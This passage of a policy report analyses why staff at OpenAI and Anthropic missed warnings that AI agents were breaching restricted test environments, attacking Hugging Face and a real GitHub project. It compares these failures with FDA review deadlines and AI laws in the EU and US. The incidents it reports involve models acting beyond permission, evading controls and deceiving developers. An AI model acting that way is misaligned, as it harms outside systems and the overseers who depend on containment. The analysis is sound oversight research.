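Still, the difficulty of foreseeing an attack on another company only partly excuses the staff, because they could have seen that agents were already doing something forbidden. They could also have paused the evaluation and repeated it later, losing little except time.

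There is better evidence that ownership was unclear. One team at OpenAI saw the behaviour in May, but the leaders responsible in July did not know what it meant. OpenAI's remedies include clearer rules about when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. The need for these rules suggests that not everyone knew the answers before.

Anthropic divided responsibility with its partner, which built the tests while Anthropic supplied the model. Each may have assumed that the other had checked the internet connection. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test unreleased models without the usual hacking safeguards to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to monitor each run live. Both companies chose remedies that address what they think the weakness was, but making someone clearly responsible might not have prevented the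 incidents, because that person could still have misjudged an alert.

Novelty also explains part of what happened. Staff had little experience of agents that worked together without permission, and Anthropic says it had never tested an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. But novelty doesn't explain the later decisions at OpenAI well, because one of its teams had seen the behaviour a month before the June alert. The people who still found it new had not been told about it, which again points to a problem of ownership.

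OpenAI responded very differently in September, when a person began within minutes to review an alert about unauthorised internet access. The company then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. Clearer rules could explain the change, but so could experience, better monitoring, or the alertness that follows a public failure. That alertness is likely to fade, so the response to an alert after a quiet year would be a better test.

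Launch pressure may also have contributed to the missed warnings. OpenAI runs such evaluations partly to decide which safeguards a model needs before deployment, so halting them can delay a launch review. But neither company's account says that anyone kept a test running to meet a launch date, and the model behind most of the break-in wasn't intended for release. The spring backlog at Anthropic is closer to the problem of divided attention, because the company built models faster than it checked them.

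Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's technical report contains no reasoning by its employees, so it is unclear what the people involved were thinking. The on-call staff in June might have thought the messages were harmless, which better training would address. They might have assumed that another team was dealing with the messages, which clearer ownership would address. Or they might have been reluctant to lose the test results, in which case they needed protection from deadlines.

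### Reviews since October 2026

Outside reviews have so far covered the models more than the staff. On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a short assessment by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). They based it solely on a report that Anthropic had written in August, and they call their assessment "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto it, although METR says the company removed nothing and no conclusions changed. Reviewers who rely only on a company's report can find weaknesses in its argument, but they can't discover a valid warning that somebody dismissed and the company never mentioned.

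Three days later, the UK government's AI Security Institute and Anthropic published analyses of a separate incident, in which the model Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during one of the institute's tests. When Anthropic replayed the test from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. This gives some support to novelty as an explanation, because staff who had learned from the other models what to expect in such tests would have underestimated the danger from this one.

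In a report of 5 November, METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast as they did before October 2025, and attributes most of the acceleration to AI (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. The backlog of spring 2026 could return if AI speeds up the building of training environments more than the vetting of them.

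In November, OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face incident had shown why it shouldn't rely on isolation alone. It now monitors its most advanced models in "most" internal and external settings, many more than before. Somebody still has to decide which settings to leave out, and could again misjudge which are safe.

METR is separately investigating Anthropic's four incidents under an eight-week agreement that the two can extend. Anthropic has given METR wide access to records and allows employees to share confidential information with it. METR can therefore ask employees who was responsible for checking the partner's tests and whether anyone had raised a concern before July.

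## Review deadlines and later safety in drug regulation

METR has only four incidents to investigate, whereas researchers who study drug regulation can follow hundreds of products for decades. They can also compare periods with different deadlines, because the US Congress set a timetable for reviewing new drugs in 1992 and tightened it in 1997. The FDA works to these deadlines until it approves a drug, but for many years it had no comparable deadlines for monitoring drugs already on sale.

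### A deadline with money attached

From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained that the FDA took too long to approve drugs. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies paid fees to the FDA, which in return used the money to hire staff and review new drugs faster. The standard deadline was 12 months, or six months for "priority" drugs, which looked like a significant improvement on existing treatments. In 1997 Congress cut the standard deadline to ten months and left the priority deadline unchanged, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008).

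The FDA promises to reach a decision on time for 90% of new drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The FDA can meet a deadline by turning a drug down, so deadlines don't force it to approve drugs it doubts.

No law compels the FDA to meet the deadlines either. But missing them could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees that pay for its staff, as Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) point out in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. A missed deadline is immediately obvious, whereas the harm from a hasty approval is uncertain, hard to measure and slow to appear. The multitask model predicts that people in this position will favour speed.

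For the first decade, the FDA could spend the fees on reviewing applications but not on monitoring drugs already on sale. When Congress renewed the programme in 2002, it let the FDA spend some of the money on safety work during a new drug's first two or three years on the market, and in 2007 it removed that time limit. Restricting fees to reviews can cause monitoring to fall behind even if its budget isn't cut, because faster reviews bring drugs into use sooner while the monitoring staff stays the same size.

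### Approvals just before the deadline

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, first studied how review deadlines affect safety with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), they found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later. FDA officials challenged their data. Carpenter returned to the question in the 2012 study, with new co-authors and a sample covering a longer period.

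The team first checked whether the deadlines had changed the timing of decisions, using data on 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug it had not yet approved. The table gives their results for standard drugs as multiples of the model's baseline.

| Month of the review | With a 12-month deadline | With a 10-month deadline |
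|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| 12 | 11.7 | 3.8 |
| 14 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The peak moved from month 12 to month 10 when Congress moved the deadline, which is strong evidence that the deadline caused the peak. The later peak is less sharp, and the fall just after it was not statistically significant. For priority drugs, the figure was 17.5 in month six, compared with 2.1 in month four and 1.5 in month eight.

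Carpenter and colleagues then took 337 drugs from the deadline era and compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at any other time. They counted four kinds of later problems, including new boxed warnings, the most serious kind of warning on a US drug label. The ranges in the table are approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the study's standard errors.

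| Later event | Approved just before a deadline, compared with other times | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| New boxed warning | Odds 3.27 times as high | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | Odds 6.92 times as high | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts (247 drugs) | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Discontinued dosage form | Odds 1.54 times as high | 0.8 to 2.9 |

An odds ratio compares odds rather than probabilities. If 5% of drugs approved at other times later needed a boxed warning, odds 3.27 times as high would mean that about 15% of drugs approved just before a deadline needed one. If 1% of drugs approved at other times left the market for safety reasons, the higher odds ratio for withdrawals would mean that about 6.5% of those approved just before a deadline did. Most drugs in both groups would have neither problem.

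The team suspects that the trouble starts in the last weeks of a review, when FDA staff settle the wording of the label and may consult outside experts. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained of having to rush labels at the end of reviews. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely than earlier drugs to go before an advisory committee. Drugs approved right before a deadline may have been especially unlikely to do so, but that result was significant in only one of two models.

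Faster reviews also get useful drugs to patients sooner. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm.

### The dispute over the data

Drugs approved just before a deadline may differ from the rest in ways unrelated to rushed review. Reviewers may approve the easy cases early, which leaves harder ones for the last weeks. Some drugs approved long after the deadline may be safer because reviewers first asked the manufacturer for more evidence.

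The 2012 study deals with some of this. Its estimates adjust for the disease a drug treats, its priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease, the manufacturer's experience and the year. The team also matched similar drugs, tried windows other than two months, and compared the drugs with others approved at the same point in a review before deadlines existed. The results varied somewhat, but no check showed significantly fewer safety problems among drugs approved near a deadline.

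Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli object in *Time Enough for Safety* that the study omits obvious confounding variables and that its data contain "several clear errors". When they corrected the data and added the missing variables, the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Lanthier and Nardinelli had also signed the FDA's 2008 letter, so they were defending their own agency's record, but they could still be right about the data.

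Because withdrawals are rare, a few errors could change the odds ratio substantially. Suppose that 100 of the 337 drugs were approved just before a deadline and that six of these were later withdrawn, compared with three of the other 237. The odds ratio would be about 5. If two of the six had the wrong approval date and belonged in the other group, the ratio would drop to about 2. The result for boxed warnings should be less sensitive to such errors if more drugs received one, but its range also begins not far above 1.

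Another team has since found a similar association. Of 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, 32% had a safety event after approval, and the rate of such events was significantly higher for drugs approved near the deadline (Brennan, 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*). This makes it less likely that errors in one dataset produced the result. But the two samples overlap in time, so they probably share many drugs, and harder cases could still explain both findings. There is strong evidence that deadlines cause decisions to bunch together, but the evidence that this bunching harms patients is suggestive and disputed.

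### Hurried decisions and neglected monitoring

Even if Carpenter is right, his evidence shows only that a deadline can worsen the decision it applies to, not that launch work crowds out later oversight. The equivalent at an AI company would be a rushed launch review, such as the shortened testing that OpenAI's staff described to journalists.

The study can't detect crowding out because it only compares drugs approved under the deadlines with each other. If the deadlines had drawn staff away from monitoring, drugs approved early and late in their reviews would both have been affected, and the comparison would not show the effect.

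The outcomes also partly reflect monitoring. A drug gets a new boxed warning only after someone notices the danger and the FDA acts on it. An agency that neglected monitoring would issue fewer warnings, so its drugs would look safer.

Because the FDA knows its review deadlines months ahead, a researcher could test whether they crowd out safety work by comparing months with many deadlines to months with few. If reports about older drugs waited longer for attention in the busy months, and the wait shortened again afterwards, that would be fairly good evidence of crowding out. The effect might still be small at the FDA, because one office reviews new drugs and another studies the safety of drugs already on the market. Deadlines would crowd out safety work only if the same reviewers were needed for both, as they were when a safety problem required a label change.

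### The weaker safety office

In 2004 the manufacturer of Vioxx, a widely used painkiller, withdrew the drug because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Senators held a hearing to find out what had gone wrong. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Drug Safety and Effectiveness*, members of Congress worried that manufacturers were not telling the FDA and the public enough about risks discovered after approval, and that the FDA was not forthcoming enough either.

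The FDA asked for an independent assessment, which an Institute of Medicine committee completed in 2006. The resulting report, *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007), says that the FDA's safety staff had no formal part in reviewing new drugs and no authority to act when a drug on sale turned out to be dangerous. The Office of New Drugs, which had approved the drug, kept that authority. By then, user fees provided over half the budget of the FDA's drug centre, and the committee judged the fee system "excessively oriented toward supporting speed of approval". MM+M, a trade magazine, quotes the committee on the "subservience of the safety function" and on "fierce disagreements" between the two offices.

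Ocasio's theory of attention in firms fits this case well. The safety office could find a problem, but the decision had to be made by people whose performance goals concerned something else. The committee wanted to put a member of the safety office on every review team, give the two offices joint authority over safety after approval, and add safety goals to the fee programme. It also wanted advisory committees to examine every new drug before or soon after approval, because the pace of reviews kept staff from consulting those committees consistently.

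The report is good evidence of an imbalance but weak evidence that the deadlines caused it. The Institute of Medicine committee did not try to establish whether there was a drug safety crisis or examine in depth how the FDA had handled individual drugs. The safety office might have been just as weak in 1991, before the deadlines. The drug centre as a whole grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, so the share of staff working on monitoring could have fallen even if their number did not.

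A lack of funds may not have been the only reason the FDA delayed giving its safety office more responsibility. The FDA blamed funding, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, said the FDA needed a deadline instead, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Drug Safety Reforms Not Enough To Fix Problems, IoM Committee Says*.

### The powers added in 2007

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 gave the FDA more power over drugs already on sale. The agency could now order a company to study such a drug. It could also require a new safety warning if negotiations with the company failed, and the law limited how long those negotiations could last. HHS, the government department that includes the FDA, reports that the act authorised more money for drug safety from user fees and general taxation.

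The law also, in effect, set deadlines for monitoring. Every year the FDA must go through its backlog of promised but unfinished safety studies, decide which ones to revise or drop, and set start and completion dates for the rest, according to an FDA report to Congress.

*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues) examined whether this made a difference by following 560 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2019. It measured the time until the FDA's first safety action, which could be a safety withdrawal, a stronger boxed warning or a public safety message. The time was an estimated 60% shorter for drugs approved after the law took effect, but the confidence interval ran from 85% shorter to 7% longer, so there may have been no change.

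Among the 91 drugs with an action in their first five years, the median time to that action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8, a statistically significant difference. This is encouraging, but it leaves out drugs whose problems emerged after five years or went unnoticed. The share of drugs with an action in that period also fell, from 20.7% to 14.4%, though this difference could be due to chance. Newer drugs may be safer, or the FDA may be missing more of their problems.

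In AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*, the researchers said that the new time limits on label negotiations could explain the earlier actions, but stressed that the study was not designed to show cause and effect. The study also found that, among recent drugs, those reviewed for more than 400 days had their first safety action much sooner than the others, which complicates the argument about hurried reviews. Perhaps difficult drugs both take longer to review and cause safety problems earlier, which is the kind of confounding Carpenter's critics had in mind.

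### Studies that companies still owe

The FDA often approves a drug while questions about it remain open, and lets the company answer them later. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* distinguishes postmarketing requirements, which are studies the company must carry out by law, from postmarketing commitments, which are studies the company has agreed to in writing but is not legally required to do.

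RAPS's *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* reports that by September 2024, companies had completed 35% of the 316 postmarketing studies that the FDA required in the 2018 financial year, and 24% were behind schedule. Although about six years had passed, some of the unfinished studies were always meant to take that long. A study of a cancer drug's effect on survival may need ten years, so being unfinished after six does not mean it has been neglected.

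The title of the RAPS article refers to a more favourable measure, the share of open requirements that were on schedule, which was 70% of 1,636 across all years. But a study can be on schedule without having begun. Under the definitions in the Federal Register (2006), a study that the company has not started is "pending" until it falls behind its original timetable, when it becomes "delayed". A company with a generous timetable can therefore stay on schedule for years before the required study produces any information about its drug.

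It isn't clear whether companies are getting slower. The People's Pharmacy, a consumer health website, quotes FDA staff as saying that 88% of requirements were on schedule in the 2015 financial year. That is well above 70%, but the two figures may not count the same set of studies. Comparisons with the years before 2007 are harder still, because "commitment" then covered both required and voluntary studies. Clinical studies made up 74% of commitments in that period. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* reports that they made up only 15% for drugs approved from 2009 to 2012. Most of the others concerned manufacturing quality. The share of clinical studies fell partly because the new definition classed many of them as requirements.

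Companies have less reason to finish studies quickly after a drug is approved. Each month of delay before approval is a month without sales, but after approval the drug is earning money, and a study can only confirm the label or make it less favorable, unless it supports a new use. The People's Pharmacy reports that the FDA admitted it had never fined a company for failing to do a required study. The FDA can lose part of its budget if its reviews are late, so the threat of a penalty for delay was much more credible before approval than after.

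The reforms moved authority and money towards monitoring, and the FDA now seems to act sooner on some problems. The evidence that it finds more problems is much weaker. The FDA also still has review deadlines and reports every year on how well it meets them.

In April 2025, the FDA cut about 3,500 jobs across all its programmes. Reviews of new products then slowed down, according to the law firm DLA Piper. The latest figures on required studies stop in September 2024, before the cuts. If the FDA now puts its review deadlines ahead of everything else, later figures should show reviews recovering while responses to safety reports slow down. That would be stronger evidence than anything in the earlier record that review deadlines crowd out later safety work.

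### Where the comparison with AI fails

A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, even if the manufacturer revises the label or the dose, so each new report adds to what doctors know about it. An AI model may change several times a year, as GPT-4o did. Each update makes part of the earlier evidence out of date and calls for another launch review, so an AI company has less time to learn about each version and more launches to distract it from overseeing the models already in use.

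AI developers can also reverse a mistake much faster, often within hours or days, as OpenAI did with the flattering update to ChatGPT. The FDA and the manufacturer have to reach thousands of doctors and pharmacies to take a drug off the market, and patients need another treatment. A hurried launch is therefore less dangerous for a chatbot than for a drug, if somebody notices the fault. This advantage doesn't apply to models that people can download and run on their own computers, because the developer can't take them back.

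The source of the deadline pressure also differs. Congress and the FDA agreed on the review deadlines, and the FDA doesn't profit from the drugs it approves. An AI company sets its own launch date and gains from meeting it. The company can postpone a launch without asking anyone, but if it decides to go ahead, no separate agency can stop it.

The FDA depends on doctors and manufacturers to report suspected drug reactions, and they fail to report many. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can often examine the conversations directly, within the limits of privacy. It could find a common harm in days rather than the years a drug regulator might need, but only if it has assigned people to look.

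## What AI law requires before and after release

Lawmakers can require companies to look for harm after release, but someone must then check whether the companies comply. AI laws in the European Union and the United States mostly leave both launch review and monitoring to the companies. Authorities usually learn of problems from reports or complaints and rarely look for problems themselves.

### Inspections and alarms

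In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways the US Congress can oversee government agencies. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. In fire-alarm oversight, it sets up procedures for citizens and interest groups to challenge the agency's decisions, and steps in when they complain. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that politicians sensibly prefer fire alarms because others do much of the searching, whereas on patrol politicians spend much of their time on conduct nobody objects to and still miss most violations.

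An AI regulator can inspect systems itself or wait for customers to complain. Suppose it has ten inspectors who can each examine six systems a year, and there are 600 systems on the market. Each system will be inspected about once every ten years, so a fault that lasts three months has about a 2.5% chance of occurring during an inspection. If customers notice the fault, such as a wrong price, they will probably complain much sooner. But they may never notice that a chatbot is steering poorer households towards more expensive payment plans, so even a small chance of an inspection is useful there.

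Alarms also work less well for AI than for many government decisions. Users see only their own conversations, so the company is usually in the best position to spot a pattern. Laws that require companies to report incidents therefore rely on the organisation with the most to lose from a report. A company that cuts its monitoring will also detect fewer incidents, and so report fewer.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

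The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed rules for high-risk systems. These include AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices, and AI for certain sensitive uses, such as choosing between job applicants. The electricity supplier's customer chatbot wouldn't normally be high-risk, but a tool it bought to screen applicants would. The Act calls the tool's maker the provider and the electricity supplier the deployer.

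Before selling the tool, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which the Act defines as demonstrating whether a high-risk system meets its requirements (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a copy of the text marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). The requirements cover risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security.

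For most sensitive uses, the provider does its own assessment. Among these uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, currently involve an outside assessor, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law usually called the Digital Omnibus. AI in a medical device or another regulated product follows that product's own procedure, which may involve an outside assessor.

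The provider must have a post-market monitoring plan ready before release, because the plan is part of the technical documentation. This requirement doesn't ensure that the monitoring happens, since a provider can write a good plan and have nobody free to follow it months later.

Article 72 requires providers to monitor a system throughout its life by collecting and analysing data on its performance. The data should let them judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Holistic AI's *Article 72*, a compliance company's copy of the amended text, adds that providers must look at how the system interacts with other AI systems where relevant. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risks, but the Act sets no minimum number of staff, records or checks.

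Article 72 has providers check a system against the same requirements as the conformity assessment, so a provider could overlook the same side effect both before and after release, as OpenAI did with flattery. The Act partly guards against this by requiring providers to include new risks revealed by monitoring in their risk management, but monitoring reveals those risks only if someone looks at the right data.

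A provider can change a system after release without a new assessment if it planned for the change in the original one. It needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is either an unplanned change that affects whether the system meets the requirements or any change to its intended purpose. Makers of medical AI can agree on similar change plans with the FDA. Such plans avoid repeated launch reviews for routine updates, but the provider has to predict which updates will be routine.

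### Deadlines for reporting harm

Article 73 sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, a part of sustained oversight that usually has none. The table shows these deadlines, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*, an official copy of the amended text.

| Serious incident | Latest report after the provider or deployer becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
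| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A provider must report sooner if it establishes a likely link between its system and the harm. It may send an incomplete report and add the rest later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days.

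These deadlines should make staff report known incidents promptly, but they do little to make anyone search for unknown ones, because they start only when somebody becomes aware of an incident. If the hiring tool wrongly rejects disabled applicants for eight months before the provider notices, the provider still meets the Article 73 deadline by reporting the problem two weeks after noticing. It may have broken Article 72 by not noticing sooner, but an authority would need the provider's monitoring records to prove that.

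The multitask model also suggests that a team with both duties might take people off monitoring to write reports, because a late report is easier to prove than a missed fault.

The reports may also be scattered across authorities. In sectors that already have equivalent rules, a provider would use Article 73 only to report breaches of fundamental rights and would report everything else under the sector's own rules, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but no single authority would see all the failures of hospital AI, for example. National authorities must pass incidents on to the Commission, but only those they receive under the Act.

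The response to an incident report may matter as much as the report's timing. Stein and Dunlop observe that incident reporting in health care works best when paired with standard corrective actions. The AI Act requires correction but leaves the provider and the authority to work out what the correction should be.

### What the customer must watch

Deployers often see harm before providers do. Recruiters using a hiring tool may notice that it has stopped recommending older applicants, while the provider sees only that the software is running. Article 26 of the EU AI Act therefore gives deployers their own duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and tell the provider and the authorities about risks and incidents.

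If the deployer can't reach the provider, for instance because the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties for that incident. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* takes this rule from the Commission's draft guidance. Under the rule, a small employer could have to investigate software it didn't write, possibly without the technical records it needs.

Deployers must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That is long enough to investigate a complaint about a recent rejection, but some problems are found later. Anthropic didn't find the January 2026 incident in its hacking tests until August. Article 26 didn't apply to those tests, but a company that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted January's by then.

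IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, an article from a privacy professionals' association, suggests that many deployers aren't ready. Companies asked for proof of human oversight tend to produce an organisation chart. According to the article, they need a named reviewer with the authority to intervene, a rule for when to do so, a way to escalate problems and a record of what happened. Most mid-sized companies have data retention policies but often can't show that these cover their AI systems. The article gives no figures, so it doesn't show how common these likely weak points are.

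### What the 2026 Omnibus postponed

The main high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its stated reasons are that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Deployers' duties moved to the same dates, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

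The Omnibus also replaced the binding template for monitoring plans with a voluntary one. The original law required the Commission to adopt the binding template by 2 February 2026, six months before the rules were due to apply (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* reproduces that wording). The Commission must now publish the voluntary template, along with guidance, by 2 September 2027, three months before duties begin for providers of hiring tools.

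According to the Official Journal of the European Union, the change lets providers fit monitoring to their own organisation. This is reasonable because a hospital device and a hiring tool need different checks. But if every provider records different things, a regulator will struggle to compare them or notice that one has halved its monitoring.

The Omnibus may not have postponed the monitoring duties at all. Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows that it deferred only three sections of the Act's Chapter III, while Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI*, an entry in a database of regulation, accordingly lists both articles as applying to AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026.

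That is a possible literal reading, but it has little practical effect. The deferred sections include both the rules that classify a system as high-risk and the requirements a provider would monitor it against. The Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the deferred rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. The better reading is that providers will have to monitor under Article 72 from December 2027 at the earliest.

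The exemption gives companies a new reason to launch early. A provider that lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as the design stays the same. Launches may therefore cluster in autumn 2027, much as drug approvals do before the FDA's deadlines. If they do, many systems will enter use just before the monitoring rules begin and remain exempt from them.

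The exemption for systems released before the deadline may also discourage some repairs. A significant design change after that date makes the whole Act apply to the system, including the requirement for a conformity assessment. If monitoring found a fault that only a redesign could fix, the provider would have to weigh the repair against the cost of complying. Most AI products change often, so many may lose their exemption within a year or two. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

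### General-purpose models

ChatGPT and Claude come under a different part of the Act, which covers models that can do many kinds of task. The Omnibus did not postpone this part. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. These duties have been in force since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026.

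Article 55 requires providers to evaluate models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming), according to DATUREX's *Art. 55 AI Act*. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development, release or use, track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, and protect the model from theft and attack (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*). The words "or use" extend the duty to assess and reduce risks past launch, but the article doesn't specify how much monitoring is enough.

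The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific. It is voluntary, but signatories can use it to help show that they comply with Article 55. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories promise to gather information after release, for example through user feedback, bug bounties and privacy-preserving analysis of logs, and to give independent evaluators free access to their models for this purpose. They also promise to provide enough staff, money and computing power to manage systemic risk.

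The Code sets incident deadlines similar to those in Article 73 and adds a five-day deadline for serious security breaches, such as the theft of a model. A signatory must also give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report on each model at release. If the model is among the signatory's most capable, it must update the report at least every six months.

However, a company can skip the six-month update if the model hasn't changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. The second exception saves work on a model that will soon be surpassed, but it also lets a launch displace some oversight, because the company doesn't have to report on the model people are using. Users may stay with the old model for months, as many did with GPT-4o.

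The Code concentrates on four severe risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation. Signatories must consider other systemic risks too, but a company could follow the Code closely and still give little attention to a chatbot that makes some users more isolated.

### American state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and reserves most duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework that explains how they handle catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model, but the law does not require government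 approval for a release.

After release, a developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If death or serious injury is an imminent danger, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents, and the law protects employees who warn of catastrophic danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

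Few of the failures described so far would clearly count as critical safety incidents. ChatGPT's flattery had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face break-in wouldn't qualify on that ground. It might qualify as a case of a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

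The law does more for monitoring by requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks. If a framework promises that staff will monitor a model in use, that promise becomes enforceable, and outsiders can check the company's conduct against it. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI disagreed, arguing that those safeguards applied only under conditions the model didn't meet. But enforceability also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep its promises vague.

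New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar disclosure duties. Large developers will have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. The law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess these developers and publish annual reports. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Because the office has continuing responsibility, it could do some active checking for problems, but how much will depend on its staff and on what it asks to see.

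Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits, starting in 2028. This is closer to a patrol, because an auditor looks whether or not anybody has complained. To detect whether launches crowd out oversight, an audit would have to cover the whole year's records, because a company that expects an auditor in October can clear its alerts in September, even if nobody read them during a launch in May.

These laws may be changed or struck down. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

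### Government agencies that use AI

The US government regulates its own use of AI more strictly than it regulates AI companies. Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, applies to federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious consequences for people. An agency must test such a system and assess its likely impact before using it, then monitor it for harm and for changes in its performance or setting. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply.

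If a system doesn't comply, the agency must stop using it for the high-impact purpose. This gives monitoring some of the force of a blocking evaluation. However, each agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver, for instance if compliance would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report waivers to OMB, so an outsider could count how often agencies waive monitoring and how often they waive testing.

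Australia tells its agencies in more detail what to watch. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 38* lists 12 criteria for work after deployment, including drift, misuse, cost and how well staff work with the system. The criterion on unintended consequences includes looking for missing data, such as a group of people who have stopped using the service. Few monitoring systems would catch this, because people who leave produce no conversations to read and may not complain. But a longer list requires more staff, and the list doesn't specify what to drop when an agency has too few.

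### Voluntary testing by governments

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute employ technical experts who test models themselves, which few regulators can do. Neither can require a developer to cooperate or block a release. In August 2024, when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that provide for access before and after release.

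The fullest account of this work, Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), describes how both institutes attacked the filters that stop the company's models from helping with dangerous requests. Anthropic gave the institutes early versions of the filters, models with and without protection, internal documents, and the scores the filters assigned to each attempt. The teams were in contact every day during critical phases.

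The testers found weaknesses before and after deployment. Anthropic repaired some individually, and after one attack it redesigned the system so that similar attacks would fail too. The company says repeated work let testers find more complex problems than a single evaluation would have. This is good evidence that outside testing can remain useful after launch, although it comes from a company with an interest in showing that cooperation works. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the work took place after release.

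Even testing after release is different from monitoring. An expert who attacks a released model's filters learns what a determined attacker could do, but not what millions of ordinary users experience. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the institutes examined users' conversations. Both institutes concentrate on security and severe misuse, so neither is likely to find out that a chatbot is giving people bad advice about their medicines.

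The institutes' work is a form of patrol, because their testers look for faults before anyone complains. But the company decides whether to give them access, and may come to regret it. The institutes therefore depend on good relations with companies, which could make them slower to publish embarrassing findings.

### Powers, staff and enforcement

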